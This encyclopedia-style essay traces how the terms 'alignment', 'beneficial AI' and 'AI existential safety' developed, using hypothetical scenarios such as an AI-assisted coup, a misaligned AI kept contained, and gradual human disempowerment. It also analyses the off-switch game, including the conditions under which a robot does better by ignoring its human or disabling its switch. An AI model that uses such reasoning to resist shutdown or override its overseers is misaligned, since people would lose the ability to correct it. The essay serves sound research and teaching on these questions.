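# "AI existential safety", "beneficial AI" and other terms that separate alignment from good outcomes

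## What "alignment" came to mean and what it leaves out, 2001–2018

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals people intend. Many researchers came to it out of fear that a very capable system with the wrong goals could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world. For years they used the word "alignment" both for their work on an AI system's goals and for preventing that catastrophe. The two are different because an AI system can do exactly what its makers intend while the world still goes badly, and people can avoid a catastrophe by means that have little to do with a system's goals, such as confining the system or not building it.

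Since 2015 researchers have proposed several names to distinguish alignment from good outcomes, among them "beneficial AI", "AI existential safety", "AI x-safety" and the half-joking "AI notkilleveryoneism". Some have also revived an older word, "control", for a narrower purpose. These names are easier to understand alongside "alignment", which by 2018 had at least three definitions in use among a fairly small group of people.

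### Four cases

The trouble is easiest to see in a few hypothetical cases.

A general who owns an AI system that does whatever he asks could use it to stage a coup. The system could plan the arrest of the cabinet, write the broadcasts and run the police afterwards, and doing all of this well would not be a malfunction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, noted in slides on what could be bad about better AI that a system's goals may match those of "a nefarious subgroup". He added that AI shares this problem with technologies such as synthetic biology.

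A badly misaligned AI can be harmless if it is contained. For example, a laboratory might train an AI that ends up with goals its developers never wanted. If they run it on a computer with no outside connection and read everything it produces, they might discover those goals and switch it off without anyone being hurt.

In the case of the competing companies, each of a thousand companies owns an AI system that serves it faithfully. Companies that let their AI make decisions outcompete those that wait for a person to approve each step. After some years, people hold few jobs, own little and have no say in anything important, although no AI system has ever disobeyed its owner.

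The last case is a poor future in which everyone survives. The AI systems do as people ask, and people ask them to make one generation's institutions and prejudices permanent. Their descendants live safely for a very long time but get only a small fraction of what was possible.

Researchers who catalogue the dangers of AI do separate some of them. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, part of the Oxford group's research agenda, has separate entries for human extinction, for human disempowerment that leaves the future much worse than it would have been under human control, and for people using AI to make dictatorships unusually repressive and long-lived.

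Intent alignment means that an AI system tries to do what a given person or group wants it to do. The general's system has it, and so do the competing companies' systems. Value alignment means that an AI system acts in accordance with someone's values, including where nobody gave an instruction. An employee who works only for the wage may try hard to do what the boss wants without caring about anything the boss cares about, and the difference shows when the boss is away and something unexpected happens. Value alignment doesn't guarantee good outcomes either, because the values could be the general's.

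Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that all humans die. The poor future involves no extinction, but it is still an existential catastrophe if the loss is large enough and nobody can ever undo it. The coup might also count as one if AI makes the dictatorship permanent, but a dictatorship that falls after forty years is a disaster of a kind the world has seen before.

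### An illustrative calculation

A little probability shows why it matters whether people keep alignment and good outcomes apart. The numbers below are purely illustrative and estimate nothing. "Aligned" here means intent-aligned, and a "good outcome" is whatever the reader would accept as one. Suppose that

- P(aligned) = 0.8
- P(good outcome given aligned) = 0.7
- P(good outcome given not aligned) = 0.1

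A good outcome can come about with aligned AI or without it, so the total adds up the two routes:

P(good outcome) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58

Raising each of the inputs by 0.1 in turn, and leaving the others alone, gives this:

| What changes | Calculation | P(good outcome) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.58 | – |
| P(aligned) rises to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
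| P(good outcome given aligned) rises to 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| P(good outcome given not aligned) rises to 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Different people would have to do the work in each row. Technical research on an AI system's goals raises P(aligned). Laws and institutions that prevent coups, or keep people from losing out to the competing companies, raise the chance of a good outcome if AI is aligned. Containment and monitoring raise the chance of a good outcome if alignment has failed.

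On these numbers, even perfect alignment would raise the chance of a good outcome only from 0.58 to 0.70. More than half of the 0.42 chance of a bad outcome comes from worlds where the AI is aligned, which contribute 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3), while worlds where it is not aligned contribute 0.18 (0.2 × 0.9).

The ranking depends on the inputs, because each improvement adds more when the situation in which it helps is more likely. For someone who thinks alignment will probably fail and puts P(aligned) at 0.3, the same step in containment would add 0.07 to the probability of a good outcome, the step in alignment 0.06, and better institutions for aligned AI only 0.03. The gain from alignment also depends on the gap between the probability of a good outcome if AI is aligned (0.7) and if it is not (0.1). If the most likely owners of powerful AI were would-be dictators, that gap could shrink or even turn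 negative, and if it turned negative, more alignment would make things worse.

The model is crude. It treats alignment as a yes-or-no property of AI as a whole, but there will be many systems, aligned to different degrees with different people. It also leaves out how much effort each step of 0.1 would take, and one measure may change several inputs at once.

Still, people who work on alignment do reason in roughly this way. In a December interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist and a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, put the expected loss from failing to align AI at 10–20% of the future's potential. He treated misalignment as one of several ways AI could go badly. The matching figure in the illustration is the gap between perfect alignment and the starting point, 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12. It falls within Christiano's range by coincidence,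 and he was estimating lost value, while the illustration uses probabilities.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

Writers could not say any of this clearly with the field's earliest vocabulary. The older name, "Friendly AI", came from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length text dated 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky wrote it at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

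The term "Friendly AI" referred to actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however much more advanced they became. Yudkowsky meant outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, and was not suggesting that engineers copy the human instinct for friendship. A solution could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a solution might work for a while but would then fail utterly. The safe assumption for designers was that nobody could constrain an advanced AI by force, which more or less rules out a contained system from the start.

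In Yudkowsky's account, a Friendly AI had to work out what is good as well as do it. A perfect one would do the right thing even if one of its programmers had the wrong idea of it, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them did. In his example, two parties on a planet fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, each convinced that its own side is safer. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send the cars to whichever side produces fewer accidents. One of his quick summaries of the aim was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". By that standard, an AI that helped a general into power would be hard to call Friendly, even if it was following orders.

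The term "Friendly AI" combined a system's goals, its competence, and the question of what is worth wanting. People at MIRI also came to want a more neutral name, because they felt "Friendly" made their work sound as if it were only about giving a machine nice values, when it also included the engineering needed to make a powerful system reliable and to let people correct it.

Russell supplied, or at least popularised, the replacement. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) was a late reply to an Edge.org discussion about "the myth of AI". One bibliography dates it 14 November 2014, though that may be the date of the discussion and not of the reply. Russell explained that the worry was about machines that make high-quality decisions, not machines that wake up and turn evil. "Quality" here means success by the measure the designers wrote down. He argued that this measure may not match human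 values, which are hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help with nearly any task.

Russell gave the argument a simple mathematical form. Suppose a system chooses the values of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. The objective doesn't constrain the other n − k variables, so the best solution will often set them to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be terrible. For example, a program that plans deliveries purely for speed may leave drivers no time to sleep. Russell proposed changing the goal of AI research from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He called this task the value alignment problem and thought that even fairly unintelligent systems would need a solution to it if they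 worked among people. In an essay for OpenMind, he said the most likely source of trouble was a "failure of value alignment", in which people, perhaps inadvertently, give machines objectives that imperfectly match their own.

That description fits the field's stock example, a paperclip factory that consumes the world. It fits the coup badly, because the objective the general gave the machine was exactly the general's own. Whether the coup is a failure of value alignment depends on whose values are meant. Russell wrote of the values of the human race and also listed the nefarious subgroup as a separate problem.

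People disagree mildly about who first used the word. In a 2020 discussion thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled that Russell had suggested it to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly as a name for the field. Another participant then asked Russell at an event and reported that he denied coining it. Yudkowsky has credited Russell specifically with "value alignment problem". These accounts could all be roughly true, since Russell could have recommended the phrase without inventing it, and "value alignment" had already appeared in an obscure 2002 conference paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter. MIRI's draft research agenda is better evidence than these recollections. According to the same thread, it still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but used "aligned AI" by 20 November.

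MIRI dropped "value" from the phrase because its staff did not want readers to equate the whole problem with value learning, the narrower task of getting a machine to learn what people value. The finished agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, gives value learning one short section, after sections on highly reliable agents and on agents that tolerate errors in their own design.

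MIRI's announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (23 December 2014), defines a system as "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it is smarter than humans and "reliably pursues beneficial goals". The definition requires both reliability and good goals, and MIRI split the work accordingly into making an agent that will pursue the goals people give it, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their inevitable early mistakes. Alignment in this sense is a property of a machine and does not guarantee anything about the world around it.

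Yudkowsky's next definition did concern the world. On 26 March 2015, he created a page on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defined the term as the "overarching research topic" of how to develop sufficiently advanced machine intelligences so that running them produces good outcomes in the real world. Both "advanced" and "good" were placeholders for ideas still under debate. He treated "Friendly AI" and "robust and beneficial AI" as other names for the same problem.

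Yudkowsky explained that "alignment" draws on the image of a rocket, which engineers have to point somewhere once they have built it. He disliked "control problem" because it sounded to him as though the rocket were already heading the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. He also disliked "AI safety", because it suggested that safety was an extra. Nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that stay up, since staying up is part of building a bridge, and he thought that good outcomes should likewise be part of building an AI.

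Yudkowsky's definition is broader than almost everything else on the page. The rocket comparison is about direction, which is a property of the rocket itself. Nearly all the research topics he listed concern the design of a single agent: how to make it accept correction, how to keep it from pursuing its task too hard, and how to make its reasoning transparent. But the definition covers anything that affects whether running AI turns out well, and he explicitly included debates over how fast an AI might gain capability. Read literally, it would also cover a law against using AI in a coup.

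The surviving text of the page is the version of 27 January 2017, and its exact wording can't be dated earlier with certainty. The broad idea is older, since earlier revisions gave nearly the same definition to "value alignment theory". Christiano once believed that the page came after his own, narrower use of the term, but changed his mind when he learned its date.

### Christiano's change of name

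Christiano used the term "control" before he used "alignment". His blog's index page was still titled *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* on 2 February 2016. He took the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose "control problem" covered both restraining a powerful system and shaping its goals.

Christiano (2016) ranked three terms from broadest to narrowest in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, dated 19 November. Safety covered every risk from AI. Control was the problem of keeping AI systems from competently pursuing the wrong thing. Alignment meant understanding how to build AI systems that share human preferences and values, and it included clarifying what those values are.

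Christiano recalls that he adopted "AI alignment" as his main term in 2017, after an email exchange with several people at MIRI. Bensinger objected to "control" and proposed "alignment" for what Bostrom had called the second principal-agent problem. In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act on its behalf, and in Bostrom's second one the principal is the AI's developers and the agent is the AI. Christiano took Bensinger to be suggesting that he use "alignment" only for that relationship, but later thought he might have misunderstood what Bensinger intended.

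Christiano himself still used the term broadly for a while. *AI alignment topics*, a funding note he linked to from a 2017 post, defined it as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests", which is close to MIRI's 2014 wording. He offered to fund work on several topics, including how to define the right behaviour for an AI system at all. But he limited the money to existential risk from AI's irreversible *unintended* effects on society, which would have ruled out the general's deliberate coup. He also excluded dangers that arise when AI interacts with some other hazardous technology.

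Christiano gave the narrow definition in his essay *Clarifying "AI alignment"* on 7 April 2018. He called an AI A aligned with an operator H if A is trying to do what H wants it to do. The important word is "trying". He compared the AI to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer but may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not know that the employer would mind it. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

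Christiano gave the example of an AI that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. He counted this as aligned behaviour because the AI was trying to do what the operator wanted, even though it was wrong about what that was. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "what the operator wants". On the *de re* reading, the AI would have to be trying to do the particular thing that the operator in fact wants, so buying apples would not count as aligned. Christiano added that an aligned AI should also try to do what the operator wants when deciding whether to ask about such preferences, which means weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying it would be to ask.

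An aligned AI might also make a more worrying mistake by trying to build another aligned AI and failing. So incompetence, as well as coups and competition, keeps the chance of a good outcome given aligned AI below 1.

Christiano defined alignment narrowly because he thought that broader definitions included many problems that were less urgent and would need quite different techniques. He soon regretted the remark about urgency, since a definition is a poor place to settle what people should work on, but he kept the more modest argument that distinct problems need distinct names. His new definition also excluded containment. Containment guards against an AI that has the wrong goals, whereas alignment in his sense meant preventing the AI from having those goals.

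He acknowledged that the definition was "extremely imprecise". It was unclear what it meant for an AI system to try to do something. A system's motive may differ from what its training rewarded. Evolution, for example, selected humans for leaving descendants, but most humans want many other things. He thought "what H wants" was even harder to make precise than "trying".

The word "alignment" spread without an agreed definition. An alignment newsletter started in April 2018, and a research website took the name Alignment Forum in July. At the end of that year, Carroll (2018) found no single accepted definition in the literature in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, and picked out Christiano's as a simple one that had gained a decent amount of traction. In *Current work in AI alignment*, a talk dated 3 April 2020, Christiano used the term "intent alignment" and separated it from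 competence. He again gave "intent alignment" as the more specific name for what he meant in his interview with AXRP.

### The broad and the narrow definition side by side

Put the Arbital definition next to Christiano's and run the four cases through both.

| Case | Alignment failure on the Arbital definition (running the AI produces good outcomes)? | Alignment failure on Christiano's definition (the AI tries to do what its operator wants)? |
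|---|---|---|
| The coup | Yes. The outcome is bad. | No. The system is trying to do what the general wants. |
| The contained system | Not obviously. Running it did no harm. | Yes. It was trying to do something its developers did not want. |
| The competing companies | Yes. People lose their place in the world. | No. Each system serves its own company. |
| The poor future | Yes, if "good" demands more than survival. | No. The systems do as people ask. |

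They disagree on every row, with some doubt about the contained system. Running it produced nothing good or bad, and an author who disliked the picture of wrestling with a rocket would hardly have called that a success. MIRI's 2014 definition falls between them. The contained system doesn't meet it, and neither does the general's, assuming that military dictatorship is not a beneficial goal. It is unclear whether the competing companies' systems meet it, because each system's goal may be beneficial on its own and the harm comes from all of them together.

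People used the word "alignment" for years while meaning very different things by it, probably in part because they were mostly thinking of a case in which a highly capable AI acquires goals nobody intended, escapes human control and kills everyone. That is an alignment failure on any of these definitions. Christiano also judged that nearly all of MIRI's research fitted his narrower definition, so the difference seldom showed in day-to-day work.

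The calculation above only works with a narrow definition of "aligned". If the word means that running AI produces good outcomes, then P(good outcome given aligned) is 1 by definition, and the 0.7 has to be included in P(aligned) instead. The coup and the competing companies then become unsolved parts of the alignment problem, and a researcher who has found a way to make AI systems try to do what their operators want has solved only part of it. On the narrow definition, the same researcher may have solved the whole problem and still face a 30% chance of a bad outcome. "Alignment is the most important problem in the world" can therefore mean two quite different things, and a listener usually can't tell which one the speaker intends. People also argued about which definition to use, above all in 2023.

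People still used "alignment" in the broad sense after 2018. *Alignment*, a July 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces the call for papers for a special track on AI alignment at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The organisers asked for work on modelling human preferences and overseeing superintelligent systems, but also on attackers trying to misuse AI systems and on policies that spread the benefits and risks of AI fairly across society.

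## "Beneficial AI", from 2015

While MIRI was settling on "aligned" for a property of machines, a much larger group of researchers began to use "beneficial" for what machines should do for people. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), then a volunteer-run non-profit concerned with existential risk, gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Galef (2015) announced the resulting open letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*.

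### The open letter

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, observed that AI research had so far focused on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". A route planner, for example, works equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car. The letter recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which it explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including Yudkowsky, Christiano, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory.

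Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who signed, admitted that the request might seem odd, since hardly anybody wants harmful AI. But he pointed out in *Don't be evil and make things better* that researchers had mostly tried to make AI more capable or useful. By "useful" they usually meant good at some task, such as translation or driving, rather than good for the world.

A longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), set out the research itself. It described the goal as AI that benefits society and is robust, meaning that those benefits are guaranteed. Its topics included forecasting which jobs machines will take over, the law on self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, and designing a very capable system that doesn't resist shutdown. "Robust" covered much of what people would ordinarily call safety: proving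 that a system meets its specification, choosing the right specification, keeping attackers out, and letting people correct a running system.

The letter's short explanation doesn't fit this list very well. Whether the general's AI system fits the explanation depends on whose wishes count, as with "value alignment". Research on unemployment and inequality needs a wider idea of benefit, under which an AI that replaces an employer's staff may not be beneficial even if it does everything its owner asks.

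People soon used "beneficial" and "safe" almost interchangeably. Within days of the letter, Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research and explained the gift in terms of both "AI safety" and "keeping AI beneficial for humanity". *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (Conn, 2016) uses "AI safety research" and "beneficial AI research" without distinguishing them. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) explicitly combines the two ideas, using "beneficial AI" as shorthand for AI that is both safe and beneficial.

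### Berkeley and Asilomar

Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in August 2016. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, reported that most of the money came from a $5,555,550 grant from the funder Open Philanthropy, and described the centre's subject as value alignment. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) described it as a centre for AI safety. Russell (2017), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, wrote that the centre aimed to reorient AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". These three descriptions appeared within about six months, and probably nobody involved thought they conflicted.

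Russell presented those slides at FLI's second conference, Beneficial AI 2017, at Asilomar in California. FLI's staff compiled a long list of opinions on how people should manage AI, reduced it to draft principles, and surveyed the participants before and during the meeting. They kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants, according to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

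The first of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is that research should aim at "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Later principles separately cover safety, value alignment, human control, shared benefit, and catastrophic or existential risk. The participants used "beneficial" for the whole collection and more specific words for its parts.

In *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Conn (2017) interviewed the philosopher Patrick Lin, who agreed with the goal but found "beneficial" unclear, because it means different things to different people and AI can rarely benefit everybody. John Havens, who ran an AI ethics programme at the engineering association IEEE, liked the word for that vagueness, because anyone who uses it has to explain what the benefit is and who gets it. Susan Craw, a computer scientist, thought "undirected" was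 the strange part. Her objection is reasonable, since the paperclip factory is well directed but has the wrong goal.

Havens reasonably hoped that the word "beneficial" would lead people to have that conversation, but most of those who adopted the word did not have it. Russell did, and he gave an unusually exact answer.

### Russell's definition

In Russell's account, AI researchers borrowed their definition of intelligence from humans, who are intelligent to the extent that they can be expected to achieve their objectives. Researchers applied the same test to machines and supplied the objectives themselves. Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, proposed a different standard, under which a machine is beneficial to the extent that people can expect it to achieve "our objectives" rather than its own. A chess program that wins is intelligent by the old standard, but it is beneficial only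 if somebody wanted it to win.

Beneficial AI differs from Christiano's intent alignment because it concerns what a machine's actions can be expected to achieve, which depends partly on the machine's competence. A well-meaning AI that keeps buying apples for someone who wants oranges is aligned in Christiano's sense but not very beneficial.

"Beneficial" also asks for more than "safe", because a machine that is never used is safe but does no good. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) put the benefit forgone at about $13.5 quadrillion, the present value of the extra income from raising everyone on Earth to a living standard that is respectable in a rich country. Russell also disliked treating safety as a separate speciality. He told his 2019 audience that "it isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI", and at Asilomar he had compared AI researchers with civil engineers, who say they design bridges without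 adding that the bridges stay up. Yudkowsky had used nearly the same comparison to argue for "alignment".

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed three principles for building beneficial machines. He restated them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and in slightly simpler words they are:

1. The machine has one aim, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
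2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

"What people do" includes commands, requests, inaction and the institutions people build. The Asilomar version of the principles used "values" where the book uses "preferences". Preferences are easier to put into a mathematical model, but they are further from the ordinary idea of benefit. For example, a gambler may strongly prefer another evening at the casino even if it would not benefit them.

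### What "provably beneficial" would prove

Russell and his co-authors had themselves explained why such a proof is difficult. A typical theorem about a computer system states that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the system's behaviour will meet certain requirements. But the assumptions may be false in the real world, or the requirements may be wrong. Their example was a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. One could prove that it meets this requirement perfectly. They concluded that nobody could straightforwardly prove a machine beneficial, because "beneficial" had no formal definition.

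CHAI's researchers described the relation between a person and a machine as a game in which both players receive the person's payoff, but only the person knows what it is. They first called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and later an assistance game. Russell hoped to prove that the person is better off with the machine. He planned to start with simple games and gradually make them more realistic.

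An example in Russell's 2019 slides shows how information passes between the players. A person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, but the robot doesn't know either value. The person can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Two staples are worth $1.02 and one of each $1.00, so a person working alone would make staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, for a total of $46.92. The person does best by giving up two cents and making one of each, because the robot then infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

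### The off-switch game

The best-known result of this kind concerns shutdown. Russell had argued earlier that capable systems will prefer to stay in existence. If so, a robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues examined when a robot that is uncertain about its objective would leave the switch enabled.

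The robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to its being worth −8. The human knows which is true and blocks the action if it is bad.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
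|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −8 | 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting wins by 3.2, which is exactly the expected harm that the human prevents (0.4 × 8). The robot doesn't need any special respect for the switch. It wants what the human wants, and the human presses the switch only when that makes things better. In general, if U is the action's value to a perfectly rational human, waiting beats the robot's next best option by

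Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

In this example, that is the smaller of 6 and 3.2. Neither quantity can be negative, so such a robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this with the familiar theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

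The table also shows the difference between "safe" and "beneficial". Switching itself off is completely safe and is worth nothing.

But humans make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 3.2e, or 6 − 9.2e.

| Chance of a human error | Value of waiting | Advantage over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
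| 0 | 6.00 | 3.20 |
| 0.1 | 5.08 | 2.28 |
| 0.2 | 4.16 | 1.36 |
| 0.3 | 3.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 2.32 | −0.48 |

If the human errs more than about 35% of the time, the robot serves them better by ignoring them. This threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. If it puts the chance at 0.95 instead of 0.6, acting at once is worth 9.1 and waiting for a human who never errs is worth 9.5. Waiting is then the worse choice if the human's error rate is just over 4%.

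The paper's own model of error is a little kinder, because its human errs less often when more is at stake. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and a correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the action's real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, as lightning might cause it to. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows roughly what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch.

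Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, since a robot with no idea what people want is useless to them. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. They acknowledged that a robot with other sources might do better by disabling the switch, finding out what it needed to know, and then deciding for itself. Later papers rebuilt the model on firmer game-theoretic foundations. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats it as a game with incomplete information. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) rejects that version as too artificial and replaces it with one in which the human sends messages about preferences.

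All these results make the large assumption that the robot already has the right aim. It is designed to maximise the human's payoff and is uncertain only about what that payoff is. Getting a real AI system to have that aim is most of what other researchers call alignment. In terms of the earlier illustration, the theorem describes how one kind of aligned system would behave, but it does not raise P(aligned).

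### Whose benefit?

The game also has only one human. Suppose instead that the action is worth +10 to Ann and −8 to Ben, and that the robot knows both figures and works for Ann. It proposes the action, Ann allows it, and the robot is provably beneficial to Ann even though Ben loses 8.

A robot that works for both of them has to weigh their interests against each other. With equal weights it should go ahead, because 10 is more than 8. If Ben's weight is above about 56%, it should not. We can prove that the robot maximises the weighted sum, but people still have to choose the weights.

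Conn reported an early version of this objection. Adam Elkus had argued in Slate that the real question was which humans should decide a machine's values, and that Russell attended only to the engineering. Conn replied that Russell raised both questions in all his published talks, which seems fair. A slide from 2019 headed "One robot, many humans" starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which says that if people have the same expectations about the future, any policy that can't be improved for one person without hurting another maximises some weighted sum of their preferences. People's expectations differ, and in work with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai, Russell found that the weights should then shift over time towards those whose predictions turn out to be right. This result is surprising and could be unwelcome to people who are bad at forecasting. Russell also proposed giving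 no weight to sadism, pride and envy, and listed the "utility monster", an imaginary being that enjoys everything so much that a simple sum would give it everyone else's share.

In a February 2025 talk at Oxford on provably beneficial AI, Russell still left open whose preferences AI should attend to. According to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, he asked whether they should be those of its designer, its user, everybody, or some mixture, and how much future generations should count.

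Misuse is a separate problem. In the coup, a robot that defers to its human helps the general, who can stop it whenever it seems about to do something he doesn't want. Russell wrote that even if researchers solved every technical problem, a would-be world ruler might remove the safeguards and deploy a badly designed system. He had little optimism about preventing this, given the world's record against malicious software. He also feared that designers would make AI slightly too helpful, and that people would then let machines run everything and gradually become too feeble to take over again.

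The thousand competing companies are an even harder case for the definition, because each company's AI is beneficial to its owner. If "our objectives" means everyone's objectives, the companies' systems fail the definition. But whether a machine is beneficial then depends on what all the other machines are doing, and nobody could prove that a machine is beneficial by studying a game between it and its owner.

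### Where the term went

The word "beneficial" spread widely in mission statements. OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held another conference in 2019 under the name Beneficial AGI. A resolution introduced in California's legislature in 2023 recites the Asilomar principles in full, as LegiScan records. In 2026 FLI still described its work as steering technology "towards benefitting life and away from extreme large-scale risks". The phrase mentions risks separately because "benefitting life" doesn't clearly include avoiding them.

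The United Nations' AI for Good summits use a similar term. In his keynote at the 2020 summit, Russell said that nobody knew how to define "good" for a machine, according to AI for Good. Researchers also use looser terms such as "safe and beneficial AGI", which Steven Byrnes has used for the larger project of making the future go well. Even "provably beneficial" is now used more loosely. Cheng explained it as AI whose actions people can bound and control with mathematical guarantees, which would include a securely contained machine that was useless.

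The vagueness of "beneficial AI" very likely helped at the start, because people with different worries could all ask for it. The computer scientist Dan Weld, who signed both the letter and the Asilomar principles, told FLI that he worried much more about lost jobs, and about terrorists programming an AI to kill, than about an AI deciding to kill by itself. Roman Yampolskiy, who also signed both, wanted researchers to assume that AI would become as capable as possible and to prepare for that. Weld and Yampolskiy might not have signed a letter about extinction together, and LeCun and Yudkowsky almost certainly would not have.

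The word's breadth also made it poor at distinguishing problems. It did separate good effects from mere capability, a distinction few AI researchers discussed in 2015, and Russell's definition separated a machine's objectives from people's. But it covered both extinction and unemployment, so hearing that a laboratory worked on beneficial AI didn't tell a listener whether it worked on either. A more specific text can also attract many signatures. FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It had more than 134,000 signatures in 2026, about twelve times as many as the 2015 letter, although FLI was by then addressing the public rather than mainly AI researchers.

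## "AI existential safety", from 2020

Critch and Krueger (2020) wanted to study extinction in particular, so they needed a narrower term than "beneficial AI". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* used "existential safety" to mean humanity's survival alongside AI. Andrew Critch worked at CHAI, Russell's centre in Berkeley, and David Krueger at the University of Montreal. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They suspected that researchers preferred to explain their work by its near-term uses, and that sensational media reports put some academics off the subject.

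Critch and Krueger avoided the question of what makes AI beneficial because people's preferences are vague, changeable and in conflict. People can agree more easily on what extinction is and that they don't want it. For the same reason, Critch and Krueger left out futures in which people survive but do badly, including the poor future among the four cases. They also set aside whether humanity would count as extinct if only digital copies of human minds remained.

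They thought that if humanity died out within a century, human activity would almost certainly be the cause. No natural event has wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's law of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of times it has happened in n trials. With s = 0 and n = 100, that gives 1/102, or about 1%, for a natural extinction in the next century. They called this calculation naive, but it suggests that people create the larger dangers.

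### Safety, ethics and existential safety

On a Future of Life Institute podcast (2020), Critch explained what was wrong with the name "AI safety". *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), an essay published that October, quotes him at length. Around 2015 and 2016, talking about safety became respectable for AI researchers, and people worried about extinction began to use "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. Critch then heard several of them say that navigation for self-driving cars was not really AI safety, which makes no sense to anyone who doesn't know the euphemism.

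Critch also thought that "safety" suggested the wrong kind of harm, because the word usually brings to mind something sudden and local, such as a car crash. AI might instead destroy humanity over several years through the combined effects of many systems, much as pollution builds up from many cars. People often call the principles that prevent this kind of harm "ethics", because they help many parties live together without ruining things for each other.

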